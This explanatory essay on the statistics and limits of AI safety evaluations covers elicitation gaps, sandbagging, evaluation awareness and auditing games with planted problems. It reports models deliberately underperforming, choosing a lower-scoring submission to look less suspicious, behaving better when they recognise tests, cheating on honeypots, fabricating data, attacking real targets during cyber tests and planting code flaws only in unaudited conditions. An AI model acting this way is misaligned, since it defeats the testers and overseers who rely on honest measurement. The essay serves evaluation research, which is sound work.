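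The trials must also resemble real use. If a model fails only on a kind of request that is common among users but absent from the test, it can pass any number of trials and still fail often in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is unsurprising because most users aren't trying to cause harm. The comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those of real attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts.

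### Null results that were too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn the zero-failure calculation into a formal test. A regulator chooses a threshold rate, say 1%, and the test presumes the model is dangerous unless the testers can show that its true success rate at the dangerous task is below that threshold. A run of 100 trials with no successes isn't enough, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would produce that result 37% of the time. The testers need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 with one.

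The paper also derives a sequential version, in which testers check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is sufficient. This saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing many capabilities at once requires more trials. With 20 dangers and one permitted error rate of 5% across all of them, the simplest correction allows 0.25% for each, which doubles the number of clean trials needed per danger from about 300 to about 600. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability were statistically underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support that conclusion at the thresholds their own policy claims implied. An underpowered null result isn't evidence that the capability is present.

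Kaur asks a more demanding question, which is whether a clean run can distinguish a worrying failure rate *p* from an acceptable one of half that size. The likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]^*n* ≈ e^(*np*/2)

With 520 prompts, the ratio is about 14 if the worrying rate is 1%, but only 1.3 if it is 0.1%. Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed budget its *evidential ceiling*. With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run can't halve the odds of danger if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

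The derivation is correct and, as Kaur says, elementary. It rests on a result that medical statisticians published in 1983. But Kaur makes one mistake in the preprint, claiming that when the choice is between a model that can produce a rare harmful output and one that can't, a null result has a likelihood ratio near 1 "whatever *n* is". That holds only when *n* is far smaller than 1/*p*. By Kaur's figures, a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 5,000 trials only 0.7% of the time, so a clean run would favour the model that can't produce the output by about 150 to 1.

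Kaur's result supports using benchmarks to test for common failures. If the worrying rate is 1%, testers should expect about five failures in 520 prompts. Even a run with one failure would then be evidence for a lower rate, and a run with none would be stronger evidence. This reasoning works for harms such as rude replies, where the rate is what matters, but not for a harm so severe that a single instance is unacceptable.

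Higher stakes require stronger evidence. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should want a likelihood ratio of 100. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

In the preprint, Kaur also audits eight test suites, using only the number of items in each and assuming the failure rates. One suite measures whether models wrongly refuse *safe* requests and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so the audit shows only what tests of these sizes could detect. If a new model's failure rate were 0.5%, half its predecessor's 1%, the suites' chances of detecting the improvement would range from 15% to 59%. Detecting it reliably, at 80% power, would take about 3,700 prompts per model, and the largest suite has 2,100.

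Human trials face the same problem with much smaller samples. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI help had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a conventional significance test on groups of this size would have detected the increase little more than a quarter of the time.

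In an analysis made after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The help might have made novices a quarter less successful, made no difference or more than doubled their success. The trial is evidence that these models did not make laboratory work easy for novices, since almost everyone failed with or without them. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, and even weaker evidence about models released a year later.

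### When the test measures something else

No ethical experiment can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with an AI model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives this as an example of why testers rely on proxies, such as whether a model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A proxy's validity is how well it stands in for what testers care about. A null result is informative only if a model that could enable the real harm would very probably give a positive result on the proxy.

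Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that more trials reduce sampling error but can't repair an invalid measure. They imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". The test could be perfectly precise, but a million trials without that word would provide no evidence about safety. They apply this argument to the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. The rate means little until testers state what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what resources they can use.

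Refusal may be the most common invalid proxy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Ryan reports one of the company's examples in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test of refusals but would fail users in a crisis, who need support and a way to reach human help.

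Single-message tests have a different weakness. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the aim is clear from the whole conversation. A single-message test cannot find this failure, so the failure belongs in *u*, and adding more single-message tests won't help. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

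A test can also find nothing because the grader misses harmful responses. Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and Business Standard reports that such a judge may rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even when it also includes the harmful information. If a judge misses 30% of harmful responses at random, testers can compensate by running about 43% more trials, but more trials won't reveal a type of harmful response that the judge always misses. Test questions in the training data, which can inflate a capability score, can also make a model look safer than it is on a safety evaluation.

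*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe each failure is. It adds that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the existing biological tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch AI attributes this largely to how little we can learn from the tests, and it still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions.

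### Failure at easier tasks

A null result can still be very good evidence when a model fails at something much easier than the harm. We don't need thousands of trials to know that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, can't take over a power grid, because it can't do far simpler things. *Safety Cases* (2024), which surveys the arguments developers could use to justify a deployment, rates arguments from inability as potentially strong when developers demonstrate a large margin of safety.

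If every route to a harm passes through some component task, the harm can't be more probable than success at that component. Three hundred straight failures at the component then give an upper bound of about 1% for the harm, under the conditions tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* lists upper bounds on capabilities among the things that evaluations can't establish. The bound here is consistent with that, because it depends on the component being indispensable, which the test doesn't establish.

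A wide margin also makes it less likely that the test missed a dangerous ability. A missing tool or a bad prompt might hide a small difference in ability, but it would have to hide an enormous one for a model that could attack a power grid to look as weak as GPT-2.

Splitting a task into steps also helps testers estimate small success rates. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests it for tasks so hard that current models always fail, where testing the whole task would give an estimate of zero. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model completes each one in 10% of attempts. If the steps are independent, the model acting alone without retries would complete the attack about once in 100,000 runs. But a user who can check each step and repeat it until it works needs only about 50 attempts on average across all five steps.

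The argument from easier tasks fails if there is a way round the component. A model with no general skill in virology might still supply a memorised protocol, and a user with laboratory training could do the step the model can't. The component must also be easier for the model, which isn't the same as being easier for people. Redwood Research observes that language models do worse on harder problems in a somewhat predictable way, which supports the argument. It also warns that models may have advantages over people at particular tasks and may succeed by strategies no human would use.

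Even when the component is both indispensable and easier, the failure has to reflect a real lack of ability, not poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance. The margin of failure must also be wider than better prompts, tools or training could close before the next test. GPT-2's failures meet all these conditions for almost any catastrophic harm.

The newest models often succeed at the easy components of a dangerous task, so developers can't cite failure on those components as evidence that the models are incapable of the whole task. Astra, for example, can already find unknown flaws and combine them into working attacks. As models pass the easier tests, developers switch to harder ones, and failing a test that is nearly as hard as the real task leaves almost no margin of safety. *Safety Cases* rates the scalability of inability arguments as weak for a related reason: a system able to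 automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

Developers can at least track how close models are getting to dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing over time, recommends dividing effort between tests near the estimated limit of models' current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. When a model starts to pass the easier components of a dangerous task, its remaining failures become weaker evidence that it can't cause the harm, although it has not yet shown that it can.

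## How can testers know they have drawn out the most a model can do?

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, ran the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone could get it to do. Here the gap was 95 percentage points, and nobody could have known its size from the first result.

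### Prompts and repeated attempts

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a finished model through tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Because different techniques help with different tasks, the survey converts their gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a prompting method raises a score by as much as training the model with five times the computing power would, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are estimates, since the survey involved no new experiments.

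The techniques matter more now than they did in 2023. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly improve through work done after their initial training.

Prompting takes the least effort of the methods, but testers can never exhaust it, because there is always another prompt to try. Small details in a prompt can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A more forceful technique is *prefill*, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses prefill because it needs no examples or training and partly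 recovers an ability that a model has learned to suppress. But *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found prompting unreliable when tested on models with hidden abilities.

Repeated attempts can show that some of a model's failures were bad luck. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 71% on a single attempt to 100% over repeated attempts, so no flaw in the set was beyond the model in that scaffold. The single-attempt score couldn't have shown this, because a problem the model solves one time in five will usually appear as a failure, just like one it can never solve.

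### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares how efficiently a model and a human play, measured by the number of actions they take. It isn't a test for danger, but it provides an unusually clean measurement of what a scaffold can add. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published the model's results with two scaffolds, or "harnesses", on the same semi-private set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

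| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows too long, the adapter *compacts* it, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version so that Astra can build on its previous work.

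Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the adapter. The gain from more reasoning depended almost entirely on the scaffold, so testers who measured the effects of reasoning effort and scaffold separately would have got the wrong total. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

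Spending was a poor guide to how well the testers had elicited the model's ability. The most expensive run cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while the highest-scoring run cost less than $19,000. A developer that reports spending a large sum on elicitation has shown that it tried, but it may have spent the money on the wrong methods.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's surprise that the model had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on these games. Its staff read some of the attempts and found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI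 then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, as it does in its own products. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a higher score, and its post recommends its own programming interface. ARC Prize's later measurements with Astra nevertheless confirm that this kind of memory can make a large difference. On a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI would have less reason to want a higher score and might even want a lower one. It investigated the low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the score was surprising and unwelcome. A low score on a test for bioweapons knowledge is good news for anyone who hopes to release the model, so staff are less likely to go back and check the harness.

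ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. That is a sensible way to rank models, but a test meant to put an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be needs the scaffold that suits each model best. If the games had measured a dangerous skill and safeguards were required at a score of 80%, Astra would have scored well below that threshold in one harness and far above it in the other.

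Neither score shows the most Astra can do. Astra scored higher than 62.7% with the adapter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the 99.9% as reaching the limit of what the evaluation can measure. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but its score could hardly rise any further. Harder games might again show differences between scaffolds. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

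Another scaffold, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize cautions that such results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. That is a problem for comparisons with unaided humans, but combined performance is what matters for estimating danger, because an attacker can use tools too. TNW also reports, without describing the run, that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

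### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

To check how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability whose full extent they know. For this, Greenblatt and colleagues used their password-locked models, most of which had about 7 billion parameters. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers used the score with the password as the measure of full ability, then tried to reach that score without the password.

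Fine-tuning on good worked answers was very effective. When a task called for a long answer, such as a program, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

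Recovery was much less complete when good examples were missing:

- With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- With no demonstrations but a way to grade answers, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. It recovered most of the ability in coding. In mathematics it did worse, because the locked model imitated a model so poor at mathematics that it produced few correct answers to reward.
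- On explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

Greenblatt and colleagues worried that an ability hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to bring back, so they trained some very small models to hide an ability from the start. Unlocking the ability in these models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

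Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, extended the work to models made from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore full performance on that task in every model with a hidden ability. Training on a different task gave mixed results. In a model that hid its abilities broadly, an example from a science test also improved performance at hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. In a model that hid only its hacking ability, training on other tasks had almost no effect on hacking, and the testers wrongly concluded that the model was hiding nothing.

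Training the models to comply with harmful requests did not help either. Their refusal rates dropped almost to zero, but their scores on most tasks fell. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier experiments, which often used training data closer to the test tasks. Refusal training is only one obstacle to measuring a model's best performance, and removing it may damage other skills.

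Fine-tuning sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not underperforming on purpose. This made it harder for the testers to identify the models that were, but it is direct evidence that ordinary prompting can understate what an ordinary model can do.

These experiments give strong evidence for a narrow case, in which someone can already do the task and write down a good example. Even there, Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one testing team, so they offer no statistical guarantee. They also suspect that abilities locked by a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for reasons of its own. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that testers can't train a model on examples that nobody has. For instance, nobody can write a demonstration of a type of software attack that no human has discovered.

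### When to stop looking

As testers keep trying new methods on a model, their best score eventually stops rising for a while. The model may have reached its limit, or the testers may have run out of ideas, and a graph of the scores looks the same either way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* similarly points out that, before fine-tuning, a hidden ability and an absent one may produce exactly the same behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues could tell them apart because they had the password, but testers of a real model have no equivalent.

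Astra's scores in the Standard harness show that a false plateau can look convincing. Going from medium to high effort added 16.2 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. If each further step had added three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would have levelled off at about 73%. Such a curve would not have looked suspicious, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores typically flatten as thinking time grows. But the curve shows only how the score changes when testers raise the effort setting and keep everything else the same.

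Testers may still find new ways to draw out a model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever was holding performance back. The best score across noise levels exceeded the original by an average of 9% where a model was hiding an ability, and 4% where it wasn't. Part of both gains must be luck, because the measure takes the best of several runs. The method was too unreliable to recommend, but a later one might be reliable enough, and a model that has already passed its tests would then be able to do more than the testers reported.

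In practice, testers stop when they run out of time or money. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the testers had 160 person-hours without access to fine-tuning and another 80 with it. A more principled rule is to stop once the testers have clearly outdone any likely attacker, but it doesn't work for harm that a model might cause of its own accord, because there is no human attacker whose budget the testers can use as a benchmark. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a misaligned system might be much better at using its abilities than the testers were at eliciting them.

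### Margins, curves and independent teams

One remedy is a *safety margin*: the developer adds safeguards before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If danger begins at 80% and the margin is 20 points, the developer adds them at 60%. This assumes nobody will gain more than 20 points through better elicitation before the next test.

Developers could use earlier models to estimate how far a test score falls below the best a model can do, but that gap may differ from one model to the next. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer who added the same 25 points to Astra's 62.7% would have predicted a maximum of 87.7%, which is still 12 points too low. The comparison is rough because the two models played different sets of games, but developers would have to rely on comparisons like it.

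Measuring the margin in computing power has a similar problem. If a developer repeats its tests each time training compute grows fourfold, a single typical enhancement could improve a model by more than that fourfold increase would, according to estimates by Davidson and colleagues. We also don't know how enhancements combine. Two that are each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute might together be equivalent to a 25-fold increase, or only a fivefold one if they solve the same problem. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concludes that existing data are insufficient for good forecasts and prioritizes experiments on how well enhancements combine.

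Margins also depend on warning signs appearing in time. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks relied on a buffer between easier "precursor" abilities and dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* objects that both could appear at once if they share a cause. A change of scaffold is a plausible shared cause, since one that gives a model better memory could improve its performance on every long task at once.

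A second remedy is to plot scores against model size, training compute or elicitation effort, and extrapolate the curve. This assumes that the testers have chosen the right curve and that it will hold beyond the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compared ways of inferring models' abilities from their benchmark scores. Two common approaches, including observational scaling laws, did not properly separate a model's ability from its size. An alternative that treats abilities as separate from size but related to it was better at predicting performance outside the data used to fit it. Two testers with identical scores could therefore make different forecasts, and the worse forecast might fit the existing scores quite well.

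Extrapolation is most defensible for a factor that testers have already varied over a wide range. For example, testers who have run a model with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 might reasonably predict its performance at $30,000 with the same scaffold. They could give a range instead of a single number, then run the test to check it. Over time, a record of such predictions would show how wide the ranges need to be. But results from increasing the budget in one scaffold don't show how the model would perform in a scaffold that nobody has built.

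The third remedy is to have several teams separately try to draw out the most the model can do. This helps only if the teams have different blind spots. Teams that read the same research and start from the same open-source scaffolds are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have found the model's limit.

An independent team may also lack information it needs. OpenAI had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available, so it knew where to look when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. An outside team without that information might have spent months adjusting prompts. Developers could tell every outside team how they trained the model and which settings their own products use, then let each team choose its methods without seeing what the others had tried.

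## What can be learned from a model that may know it is being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients' expectations may affect how they feel. Researchers therefore often hide from patients who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. AI testers can't easily hide from a model that it is being tested, because the model reads the whole test and may find clues that nobody meant to leave.

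When testers choose unrealistic prompts, better sampling can correct the error. It may not help if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because its behaviour in those tests will be unrepresentative however the testers chose the prompts.

Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real uses. It misbehaves at a rate *p₁* when it believes this and *p₀* when it doesn't. If the tests match real use in every other way, then

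measured rate − real rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*p₁* − *p₀*)

The error is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it can but behaves the same in both. Suppose it recognises 30% of its tests and never mistakes real work for a test. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. The testers will then measure 0.7% instead of 1%, a small error. But this calculation assumes that the model recognises dull tests as often as tempting ones. If the 30% includes every scenario in which it would have misbehaved, the testers will measure zero.

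### Hidden ability and better behaviour

Evaluation awareness can distort both capability tests and propensity tests. A model may deliberately underperform on a capability test, which is called *sandbagging*, or behave better on a propensity test than it would elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one transcript from a test of AI research ability. The model had several submissions with unfairly high scores, and it chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Sandbagging in the broad sense doesn't always involve a plan. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by accident, for example through training that was meant to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppressed it.

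Testers can deal with a model that hides an ability more easily than with one that behaves better when it recognises a test. In the password-lock experiments, training on one correct demonstration brought a hidden skill back, and a model that then solves the problem has the skill. Training can't reveal propensities in the same way. If testers train a model on examples of lying and it then lies, the training may have created the behaviour they wanted to measure. So they have to make the test more convincing or interfere with the model's ability to recognise it.

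### How often models recognise tests

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers usually have a second AI model search the reasoning that the tested model writes before it answers for remarks such as "this looks like a test". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one of OpenAI's training runs.

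Developers' system cards also reported high or rising rates of test awareness in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. It called the rates for Claude Mythos 5 significant and said that the model does not always voice its awareness. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

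How often a model mentions that it may be in a test depends on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 21.3% of the time when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, but under 2% of the time in Anthropic's own behavioural audit. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, who compared the figures in several of Anthropic's system cards, suggests that the institute's tests may have been less realistic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) ran six open models on a set of prompts called MASK and found no sign of stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

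OpenAI expects the problem of models recognising tests to grow. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company finds that each generation of models more easily notices inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next, so testers can't assume that an old test still measures the same thing.

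### Awareness that a model doesn't voice

A model can recognize a test without saying so, so how often it mentions being tested is only a lower bound on how often it is aware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the AI Security Institute of two Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned a test in its reasoning text fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would suggest that awareness was falling. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction, the rate at which they identified tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

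To check a method for detecting unspoken awareness of testing, researchers need to know what the model recognised in each case. Asking the model doesn't fully solve this, because the question may prompt it to consider something it hadn't considered during the task. Researchers also can't label every test prompt "aware" and every real one "unaware", since a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and some real users test models for fun.

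Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that would supply this information. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training taught it to add the sign without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The model then used the sign in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the researchers told the model that HarmBench was an evaluation, and fell to zero when they told it the opposite.

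The researchers tried three kinds of internal readout, and none could reliably predict the sign. The best typically scored 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This result comes from one model with one training recipe. The sign is also an imperfect label, since it rarely appeared in tests where the model acted as an agent, even after the model had been told about the evaluation. Still, the researchers regard their set-up as an easy case in several respects, because the model relied on obvious clues.

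The uncertainty in developers' figures for unspoken awareness is therefore hard to quantify. According to Pan, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Of individual conversation turns, 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify.

### Does awareness make behaviour better or worse?

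To estimate the effect on behaviour, Anthropic suppresses the internal representations that it associates with recognising a test, then runs its automated audits again. This technique is called steering. Pan collected the resulting rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Model | Ordinary audit | With awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 8% | 17.5% |
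| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

In the ordinary audit, Opus 4.6 misbehaved a third less often than Opus 4.5. With test awareness suppressed, the two misbehaved at almost the same rate, so most of the apparent improvement disappeared. Pan recommends that developers also compare models on the rates measured with awareness suppressed. The increases for the two later models are small in absolute terms, and she does not find them very concerning.

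Even the figures in the right-hand column may be too low, since steering reduced unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6 only from 98% to 62% in one highly unrealistic setting. But they could also exaggerate the problem. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a harmless explanation from Anthropic, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. Suppressing that thought would weaken a defence that also works in real use. Steering mainly made Opus 4.6 more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, which fits this explanation. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the largest increase in that model was in unprompted deception, including fabricated data, although the rate stayed below 2%.

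Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test called "Respect warnings" with how they behaved in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, all six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

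The models' guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only approximately. Their result shows why a single correction factor won't work, since the same model may be too careful in one test and too careless in another.

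A model may also mistake reality for a test. Pan discusses incidents in which Claude agents attacked real targets on the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, sometimes apparently believing that the targets were simulated. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Pan replies that a consistent tendency to form such unreasonable beliefs should count as an alignment failure if it leads to serious misbehaviour. Such mistakes mean that *b* in the formula above isn't always zero, and that *p₁* can be larger than *p₀*.

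The newest Claude models give more reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models at the start of a honeypot task that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of honeypots, but it did cheat on a standard programming task that had exploitable flaws and was not built as a honeypot. This work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the results are what we would expect if honeypot scores were becoming less informative.

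*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 43% of audit transcripts for the closely related Mythos 5.2 reached the company's threshold for awareness that shapes a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A model that recognised a test and became more helpful would count the same as one that recognised a test and stopped cheating, so these figures do not show how awareness changed behaviour, and cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of that change.

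Other experiments, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that inserting or removing remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers of open reasoning models. This is some evidence that what a model writes about tests doesn't drive its behaviour, but it doesn't cover cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has.

### Searching models with planted problems

In an *auditing game*, one team builds models with a hidden problem and another team tries to find it. As with the positive controls described earlier, the organisers know what the problem is, so they can count how often the second team misses it.

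In the AI Security Institute's game, Taylor and colleagues gave the testers five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given a password. The other three were not sandbagging but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that might mislead the testers. To win, the testers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any other model was. They also had to give understandable evidence for each accusation.

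In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers, so the only model they cleared was hiding an ability. In the second phase, they could train the models, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Random guessing would do slightly better on average. The testers had done better in an easier practice game, though they missed one sandbagger there too.

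Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models with planted problems, and reports better results:

| Planted problem | Result |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a flaw that Anthropic worked hard to make difficult to find | Human investigators found the flaw and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models with instructions to behave oddly | An automated audit succeeded 7 times out of 10 |
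| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment from realistic training | The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the models they were compared with |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless models | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and accused neither harmless model |
| A model that put flaws into code only under conditions that did not arise in the audit | The audit missed it |

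The last row describes the most recent exercise. Anthropic's separate monitoring system caught the harmful behaviour when it occurred, but the audit alone would have cleared the model. One of the automated audit's three failures is also relevant to sandbagging, because the model was quietly doing poor research and the auditor could have mistaken this for a lack of ability.

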